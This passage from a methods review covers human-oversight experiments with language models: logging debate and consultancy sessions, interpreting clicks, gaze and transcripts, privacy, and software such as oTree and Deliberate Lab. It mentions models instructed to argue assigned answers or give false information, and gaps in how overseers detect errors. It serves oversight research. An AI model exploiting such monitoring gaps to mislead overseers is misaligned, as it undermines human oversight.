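|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Question opened | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0:24 | First answer entered | A, 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 0:41 | Message sent | Original question | 1 | 1 |
| 0:49 | Reply shown | Supports B | 2 | 2 |
| 1:10 | Reply regenerated | New reply supports A | 2 | 2 |
| 1:32 | Conversation reset | Old messages stay visible | 2 | 0 |
| 1:46 | Message sent | Asks about the rule behind B | 3 | 1 |
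| 1:55 | Reply shown | Supports B, links a source | 4 | 2 |
| 2:20 | Answer changed | B, 65% | 4 | 2 |
| 2:34 | Source opened | – | 4 | 2 |
| 2:40 | Source closed | – | 4 | 2 |
| 2:52 | Answer submitted | B, 75% | 4 | 2 |

The time to first answer is 24 seconds. The overseer sent two messages but received three replies in two conversations, so the number of turns depends on the definition, and two research teams could report different "conversation lengths" from this log.

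The overseer's probability for B rose from 40% to 75%, a shift of 1.50 in log-odds. The time stamps show that the overseer changed their answer 14 seconds before opening a source, so the source didn't prompt that change. Someone reading a summary of the session without time stamps might think it did. About 1.02 of the shift came before the overseer opened the source, and only 0.48 came after.

The discarded reply also matters because it supported B, and the overseer spent 21 seconds with it before getting the reply that supported A. A transcript of only the surviving messages would leave this out and show the model supporting A when asked the original question.

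### The screen and the model's context

After a reset like the one in the chat study by Bowman and colleagues, the old messages are still on the screen but no longer in the model's context. A researcher who saved only the screen would see the model support answer A, then switch to B after a question about B, as if it had given in to a hint. If the reset is logged, the researcher can tell that the replies are separate samples that disagree, which suggests that the model doesn't reliably know the answer.

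The overseer and the model may see different text. Study software often puts instructions in the model's context that the overseer never sees, such as an order to argue for a particular answer. In the chat experiment by Recchia and colleagues, a question like "is your first argument true?" would have referred to text that only the participant had seen. The safest approach is to save the complete text of every request to the model, exactly as the software sent it, along with a record of what the screen displayed.

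### Reading 72 conversations

The same chat experiment shows how much a log can change the meaning of an accuracy figure. Each of the 192 participants got exactly one question for which GPT-3.5's recorded answer was wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) still answered correctly. That percentage alone doesn't show how many people caught the model's error. Recchia and colleagues sorted the 72 conversations using notes in which participants explained their reasoning.

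| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant drew contradictions out of the model, combined information from several replies, or both | 40 |
| The model argued for the right answer this time and didn't plainly contradict itself | 20 |
| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The participant seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| The participant consulted an outside source, against the rules | 1 |
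| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |

Only the 40 conversations in the top row, 21% of the 192, look like oversight. That percentage slightly understates how well the overseers did, because in at least 20 conversations there was no error to catch. Excluding those leaves 172 conversations, of which 52 (30%) ended in a right answer. Even 172 is probably too many, since the model may also have argued for the right answer in some of the 120 conversations that ended in a wrong one.

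Part of the discrepancy may come from how the researchers obtained the recorded answers. Their prompt asked GPT-3.5 for a single letter, which left it no room to reason, while participants could ask it for long explanations. On the other 576 questions, the model could have talked a participant out of the correct answer it had previously given, and the results would then count that person as having rejected good advice. Researchers can avoid the problem by classifying each conversation by what the model argued in it, or by showing everyone the same saved answer, as Recchia and colleagues did in their later web experiment.

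The 40 successes are also hard to interpret without the failures. Someone who catches the model contradicting itself learns that it is unreliable on this question, but not which of the two answers is right. If they guess, they will be right half the time. For every participant who found a contradiction and guessed correctly, there could be another among the 120 who found one and guessed wrong. To estimate how well this kind of questioning works, someone would have to read all 192 conversations, ideally without knowing how each one ended.

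The notes contained information that the conversations didn't. A transcript doesn't show whether someone misclicked or changed their mind, or whether they already knew the answer or guessed correctly. Asking a short question after each item ("How did you decide?") takes little effort, although people's accounts of their own reasoning aren't always accurate.

### What clicks and reading times leave out

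Clicking on a source is the most obvious sign that someone is checking an answer, and it seems to be rare. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, had 12 undergraduates judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems from mid-2025. The software logged how often they clicked on a reference or held the cursor over it. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

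People sound more careful when they describe their own behavior. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), only 11% of participants said they didn't verify a model's output at all. The two results are compatible, because someone who occasionally checks a source can truthfully say they verify outputs while ignoring most references. But the gap is a good reason not to rely on questionnaires alone.

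A click can also be missing because the response contained no link. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 pairs of a model's response and the user's next message, taken from two collections of real conversations. Of the responses considered, 31.9% used broad language attributing information to a source, but only 1.33% included an explicit web address. The method can miss some checking by users, since someone who looks something up in another window may leave no sign of it in the next message.

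Click counts are especially misleading for comparing interfaces. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, people engaged much more with sources when the evidence appeared beside the model's output than when they had to follow external links. Reading evidence beside the output requires no clicks, so click counts would make it look as though people had stopped checking.

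People who check a model's answers less often aren't necessarily less accurate. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions each, with answers by GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. The page included links and a search panel, so the software could log the use of both. One group saw a diagram of the model's reasoning with an uncertainty figure for every step. Their link-click rate was 31.8%, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty figures, and their search rate was 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate (64.6% and 65.7%).

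The researchers suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer without outside help. The log offers some support for this, because the diagram group searched about twice as often when the model was wrong (33.9%) as when it was right (15.7%), while people without uncertainty figures showed no significant difference. Alternatively, checking may not have helped much on such hard questions. One participant who reported careful web research and great confidence scored 50%, the same score they would have got by accepting every answer.

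It also isn't entirely clear what the click figures measure. Villavicencio and colleagues describe link clicking as a yes-or-no measure for each question, but the confidence interval for one of their detailed results reaches 103%. Some of the figures may therefore be average click counts.

Time on the page is also hard to interpret. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), researchers placed an attention test inside an AI's explanation. They first assumed that participants who answered very quickly were clicking at random, but later concluded that many could solve the tasks at a glance, since participants chose correctly 65.5% of the time before seeing the AI's suggestion and 72.3% afterwards. Most hadn't read every explanation in detail. In the attention test, the AI always agreed with the participant's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. Agreement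 also cut decision times by about 46% in the study's statistical model. Excluding fast answers would therefore remove some people who had good reason to answer quickly.

A long time spent on a task is just as ambiguous, because the overseer may be reading closely, struggling or taking a break. Conversation length is ambiguous too. For example, long chats in Bowman and colleagues' MMLU data may just reflect hard questions.

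### Eye tracking, behaviour patterns and thinking aloud

Eye tracking comes closer than an ordinary log to showing what people read. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports the gaze and mouse movements of people reading model responses. On average, they paid more attention to the early part of a response than to the rest, and they spent a larger share of their time there when responses were longer. A reader may therefore pay little attention to a mistake in the last paragraph of a long answer, but an ordinary log would record only that the whole answer was on the screen. The match between mouse and gaze varied with response length, so researchers can't use one simple rule to infer gaze from the cursor. Even perfect gaze data wouldn't show whether the reader understood or believed the text.

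Researchers have also looked for combinations of small actions that go with over-reliance. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues had 77 people rank survival items, summarise an article and plan a trip with a version of GPT-4 instructed to give false information. A browser extension logged mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, key presses, copying and pasting. They cut each session into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group windows with similar sequences of actions. They checked whether each group came mainly from people who had been badly misled.

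In the trip-planning task, people with high over-reliance typically copied and pasted five or six times in a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low over-reliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they pasted. They also tended to scroll through the task page before turning to the model, and some reported that they had already formed a rough plan of their own.

The copying result is weaker than it looks because the study measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors left in the finished itinerary, and anyone who copies entire paragraphs also copies the errors in them. The result may reflect how the errors got into the answer more than how carefully people read. Some of the other interpretations also involve guesswork. The extension logged "idleness" after three seconds without input, and the researchers interpreted a long idle period before a question to the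 model as hesitation. That pattern came from only nine people, and a glance at a phone would look the same in the log.

Asking people to think aloud can help explain the actions a log records. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, used this method to compare an ordinary chat screen with one that had a slider for the difficulty of the text. Their 16 participants spent up to 15 minutes on each screen while thinking aloud. Seven described their preferred level of difficulty in follow-up messages, which a log would also have captured. One participant's comments added the reason that the chatbot seemed to misjudge how much they understood. The study wasn't about checking answers, but the same method would suit an oversight pilot. It is less suitable for the main experiment, because having to explain every step could make overseers more careful.

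### Gaps in the record

Many studies use models hosted on a company's servers, and the company can withdraw a model or change it without changing the product name. Ouyang and Narechania report that they collected their data from 1 to 7 July 2025, and warn that later updates may change how the systems use references. Dated version names are better, and each saved output should include one. With such a label, readers could tell which model wrote the opposing arguments in the chat experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Saved outputs also remain useful after a model is withdrawn, though researchers can no longer ask it new questions.

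Events can go missing too. Liu and colleagues had participants install the extension on their own computers and upload the log after each task, and they discarded logs that were incomplete because of upload errors or problems on the participant's side. Random failures are harmless, but if long sessions fail more often, the results could exclude the people who checked most carefully. Numbering the events makes gaps visible, and sending each event to the server as it occurs limits how much is lost. Researchers should also report how many sessions they lost in each condition.

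Use of outside tools is harder to detect. A large block of pasted text with no matching copy event on the study's own pages probably came from somewhere else, and frequent switching between windows is weaker evidence. Neither signal reveals use of a second device. In their web experiment, Recchia and colleagues banned AI tools and had participants record their screens, but a screen recording doesn't establish who is at the keyboard. Participants were allowed to use substitutes, and at least one passed the task to another person.

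### Privacy and consent

Overseers can put personal details into a chat without meaning to, for example by mentioning their own illness while asking a medical question. Screen recordings are riskier, since they can capture open tabs and incoming messages. Deleting names doesn't always make these records anonymous, because a job, a town and an unusual condition may together identify someone.

Researchers can reduce the privacy risk by collecting less data. The extension used by Liu and colleagues recorded the number of keys pressed and the length of copied and pasted text, but not the text itself. That is enough to study how people work, but a study of how overseers question a model needs their words. Researchers who collect those words can ask participants to leave out personal details, keep payment records separate from the transcripts, and have someone read each transcript before release.

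Transcripts are still worth sharing because other researchers can reanalyse them. Recchia and colleagues could reanalyse Bowman and colleagues' experiment only because the original team had kept full conversations, with the start and end of each question marked, and gave them access. Recchia and colleagues write that no publicly available data would have served the purpose. Where transcripts are too sensitive to publish, researchers can publish measures such as turn counts and times, and share the text on request.

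Consent to take part in a study doesn't automatically cover analyzing participants' conversations, publishing them, or using them to train other models. Participants should be able to agree to each of these separately. Training is a realistic prospect, since Recchia and colleagues have already fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of how their two best unaided researchers had investigated questions, hoping that it would learn to judge answers better. It did no better than when they asked it the questions directly.

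## Open-source software for running the studies

Most research teams program interface features, such as reset buttons and quote panels, by either adapting a general platform for online experiments or building their own website. The choice affects which designs are practical to test and whether other researchers can run the same interface.

### What the software has to do

In a live debate between two models, the software does roughly this:

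1. It assigns the overseer to a condition at random and stores the assignment.
2. It sends each debater's model the rules, the source text and the transcript so far.
3. It holds back the first statement to arrive until it has both.
4. It checks the quotes against the source and labels them.
5. It shows the new round to everyone in the session at the same moment.
6. It unlocks the overseer's text box, then locks it again after one message.
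7. It logs all of this, and resumes the session if a model fails to reply or the overseer's connection drops.

Deliberation Lab, a University of Pennsylvania platform for experiments on group discussion, creates a record for each participant when they are assigned to a condition and keeps it even if they drop out, according to its *Readers and Reviewers* guide. Without such a record, researchers can't tell whether one condition drove away more people than another.

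Slow replies might lead people to leave a study. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) puts the usual wait for a complete reply at about three seconds and cites evidence that even modest delays frustrate people and make them more likely to drop out. A debate needs two replies per round. If the software requests them one after the other, overseers in the debate condition wait twice as long as those in consultancy, and the less patient ones may quit. Requesting both replies at once removes most of the difference.

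Many chat programs make the wait less noticeable by streaming (displaying text as the model produces it). Streaming suits free chat, but it would defeat the purpose of step 3 because the overseer would see which debater started first and how fast each one wrote.

Deliberate Lab, an open-source platform from Google with a name similar to Pennsylvania's, added automatic retries for failed model calls in October 2025, according to its *Changelog*. If the original reply was only late, however, both replies may arrive, giving one debater two turns. The software therefore needs to number the turns and accept only one reply for each. Deliberate Lab logs the events that trigger a model's reply, also to prevent duplicate replies.

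### Four general platforms

oTree is a Python framework that economists and psychologists use for interactive games. Participants move through a series of pages, and wait pages hold them until the rest of their group arrives. Version 6.0 added support for calling language models, as oTree's *Version history* records. The call belongs in an "asynchronous live method", a piece of server code that can wait for the model while the server does other work. With an ordinary live method, oTree's documentation warns, the server can freeze when several participants load pages at once. If twenty people sent a message together and the server handled the three-second calls one at a time, the last person would wait a minute.

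The asynchronous version doesn't yet work with oTree's bots, the simulated participants that researchers use to test an experiment before launch, so researchers have to test the model chat by hand. oTree has a chat box for human participants but no ready-made screen for talking to a model.

Two tools make it easier to add a chat with a model to a study. McKenna's *oTree GPT*, first published in 2023, is a set of templates that run the chat on the server, which makes it easier to save every message and keep several participants synchronized. It works only with OpenAI's models, because an attempt to add other providers ran into software conflicts. Simple Chat, by Bermudez Schettino and colleagues, is a chat window that researchers can embed in oTree or in survey tools such as Qualtrics. It connects to several providers and can give each participant's model its own hidden instructions, so a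 researcher could tell the model which answer to defend.

Participants in a blinded study could learn their experimental condition from Simple Chat, because the web address of the embedded window contains the participant's ID, the model's name and the condition. Using meaningless codes for the models and conditions would help. People can also open the address outside the study, which Bermudez Schettino and colleagues warn may corrupt the data.

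Deliberate Lab requires much less programming. Researchers assemble an experiment from ready-made stages, such as a survey, a chat or a vote, and can add language models as participants or as mediators in a conversation. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deliberate Lab* that in the public version's first year, experimenters used 88 accounts to create 597 experiments with 9,195 participant entries. One AI safety researcher they interviewed used the software to measure how persuasive a model was in one-to-one debates with people.

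The platform handles the problems of live groups well. Experimenters can see who has disconnected, send attention checks and replace people who don't respond. Over the year, they sent 527 checks and removed 393 people. Participants passed 75% of the checks.

However, its chat stage is a poor fit for formal debate. When several models are ready to speak, the software chooses among them, and models set to a faster typing speed speak more often. That makes a group chat feel natural, but a debate needs equal turns in a fixed order. A researcher would probably have to program a new stage. Qian and colleagues interviewed an economics student who did this for a three-player bargaining game.

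Several other conveniences need care in an oversight study:

- Experimenters can change a model's instructions while a session is running, which helps with debugging but would give later participants a different treatment.
- Participants can go back to earlier stages, so researchers should check that nobody can revise a first answer after seeing the model's.
- An optional setting blocks pasting into the chat. It makes it harder to bring in text from another AI tool, but also stops overseers from pasting in the question or a passage they want to ask about.
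- Animal pseudonyms such as "Anonymous Bear" sometimes led models to make puns, until the developers told the models to ignore the names. Plain labels like "A" and "B" are safer for debaters.
- The public version deletes experiment data after six months, so researchers have to download it before then.

Empirica is a framework for live experiments with several people. The Deliberation Lab team uses it to coordinate participants' browsers with a central server. Empirica offers more freedom than Deliberate Lab's stages, but Qian and colleagues note that both Empirica and oTree take substantial programming skill and that neither was originally designed for language models. A research team using Empirica would have to write the model calls, the debate rules and most of the interface.

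jsPsych is a JavaScript library for building experiments that run in one participant's browser. It handles timed displays, questions and response times well, which makes it a good match for static debates. A live chat needs a separate server, partly because a secret key for the model provider would be visible to anyone who inspected the page. So does any design with several people.

| | oTree | Empirica | jsPsych | Deliberate Lab |
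|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | MIT | Apache 2.0 | MIT | Apache 2.0 |
| Recent activity | Version 6.0.14 in use, October 2026 | – | – | Changelog entry, October 2025 |
| Live model calls | Yes, since version 6.0 | Add by hand | Add by hand, with a server | Built in |
| Several people at once | Yes | Yes | Add by hand | Yes |
| Ready-made model chat screen | No, but add-ons exist | No | No | Yes |
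| Main work for a live debate | Chat screen, turn rules, quote checker | Model calls, screen, turn rules, quote checker | Server and everything live | New stage with fixed turns, quote checker |

Deliberate Lab's changelog is incomplete, so a year without entries doesn't prove that work has stopped. The August 2025 entry, for example, is only a placeholder for notes the developers meant to add. It's worth checking the latest release date of any of the four tools before building on it, because old connections may stop working when model providers change their services.

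### Code released with oversight studies

A study's own code can be a better starting point than a general platform, but "code and data" might mean a working website or just a spreadsheet and an analysis script. Recchia and colleagues link to a public repository, modulo-research/bias, under the heading "Code & Data". Carro and colleagues promise the data and code for all their experiments in FAIR-IALAB-UBA/Debate-NeurIPS26. Neither description covers the interface participants used, so anyone hoping to reuse it should check that the repository includes its web pages before planning a replication.

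How much a missing interface matters depends on the study's design. A page that displays text and collects an answer with a confidence rating would reproduce most of what participants saw in Carro and colleagues' debates, and a researcher could build one with jsPsych in a few days. Their consultancies are harder to reproduce because they were live. Recchia and colleagues' two experiments differ in the same way. The later one used saved GPT-4 answers, which anyone can display again. Reproducing the earlier chat experiment would require its buttons, its hidden instructions and a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI has since retired.

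Michael and colleagues released the code and data from their debate website. The code is the natural starting point for a live debate with human debaters because it already has the simultaneous openings, the character limits and the panel of quotes in story order. It dates from 2023 and will probably need updating. The code that Khan and colleagues released is most useful for generating debates between models and checking the quotes in them.

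### A chat study built in oTree

A recent experiment on an unrelated subject shows how far a general platform can take an oversight team. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, had 1,060 people chat with language models and rate how masculine or feminine each one seemed. They built the study in oTree 6.0.14 and ran it on Heroku, a commercial service that hosts web applications, from 12 to 16 October 2026. Each participant went through these steps:

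1. They gave consent, read the instructions and saw an illustrated guide to the chat screen.
2. They had two minutes to answer two questions about the rules. Anyone who failed saw the instructions again and got one more try. Of those in the final sample, 901 passed at once and 159 on the second attempt.
3. They waited in a lobby for a random time between three and six seconds.
4. They chatted with the model for three minutes. The screen showed the topic, a countdown and whose turn it was, and they couldn't send another message until the model had replied.
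5. They rated the model and explained the rating in at least 30 characters.
6. They repeated steps 3 to 5 until they had finished five chats.

If the model repeatedly failed to reply, the software moved the participant to a page for technical problems, and the researchers excluded that chat. They excluded 36 of 5,300 chats, including some with no complete exchange.

Most of this would carry over to an oversight study, including the comprehension check, the turn lock, the error page and the required explanation. The study would need the lobby only if several people had to start together. The published hidden instructions and model names would help anyone trying to repeat the experiment. Access to the code is restricted until the paper is published.

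The three-minute limit would be a problem in an oversight study. Participants completed an average of 6.9 exchanges with Mistral Medium 3.5 but only 4.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, perhaps partly because the models replied at different speeds. A slower model would give the overseer less evidence, so one protocol could look better than another just because its model was faster. Fixing the number of turns avoids this.

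The message limit of 200 characters is also too short for an argument, since debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues had 750. An oversight team would have to add a first answer, a probability scale and a way to reveal correct answers during training. oTree's ordinary forms can handle those. The interactive parts take more work:

- **Reset button.** For each reply, the software of Fadaei and colleagues sends the model the full history of the current chat. To add a reset, a programmer would store a conversation number with each message and send only messages with the latest number, while leaving the old ones on the screen.
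- **Evidence panel.** The page has to display the passages beside the chat and report to the server when someone opens or closes one. oTree's standard export gives the time at which each person completed a page, which is too coarse for this.
- **Second adviser.** The server has to call two models with different instructions, wait for both replies and then release them together.
- **Quote checker.** The server has to run it on every statement before releasing the round.

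Fadaei and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which would make the reset button less useful. An overseer who reset the conversation and asked the same question again would usually get nearly the same reply, and might mistake the repetition for confirmation. Rewording the question after a reset would still be a useful test.

### What closed screens cost

Xu and colleagues collected their human answers in Gorilla, a commercial service for building online experiments. Gorilla was a reasonable choice because GPT-5-mini could produce its candidate answers and smaller questions in advance, and participants didn't need to chat with it. Xu and colleagues offer their dataset and code only on request.

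Access to code can expose mistakes that an outsider could hardly find from published accuracies alone, and their own paper contains an example. After collecting the data, they found that their software had broken ties differently when choosing the model's answer than when calculating its confidence, which affected 14 questions. Correcting the mistake would have changed which questions counted as uncertain and meant collecting new human answers, so they reported the original results.

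Bowman and colleagues built a custom chat screen that other teams can't run. Those teams can imitate it from its description, but they miss small details, such as how the question reaches the model.

The larger problem arises when someone compares protocols across studies. For example, one team might run a debate on interface X and another a consultancy on interface Y, with equally able overseers and the same questions.

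| | Screen X | Screen Y |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 80% | 74% (nobody has run this) |
| Consultancy | 76% (nobody has run this) | 70% |

Debate adds four points on either screen, and screen X adds six. The published results therefore differ by ten points, and readers will naturally credit debate with all ten. To separate the two effects, a team has to run one of the missing combinations, which requires the other team's screen. The screen's effect may also differ between debate and consultancy. A list of quotes in story order, for example, might help more in a debate, where two sides quote different passages. In that case, all four combinations are necessary.

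Bermudez Schettino and colleagues want every team to use the same chat window, which would make studies easier to compare. But the window's quirks would then affect every result, and nobody would notice them. If teams release different interfaces that others can run, researchers can test a protocol on more than one.
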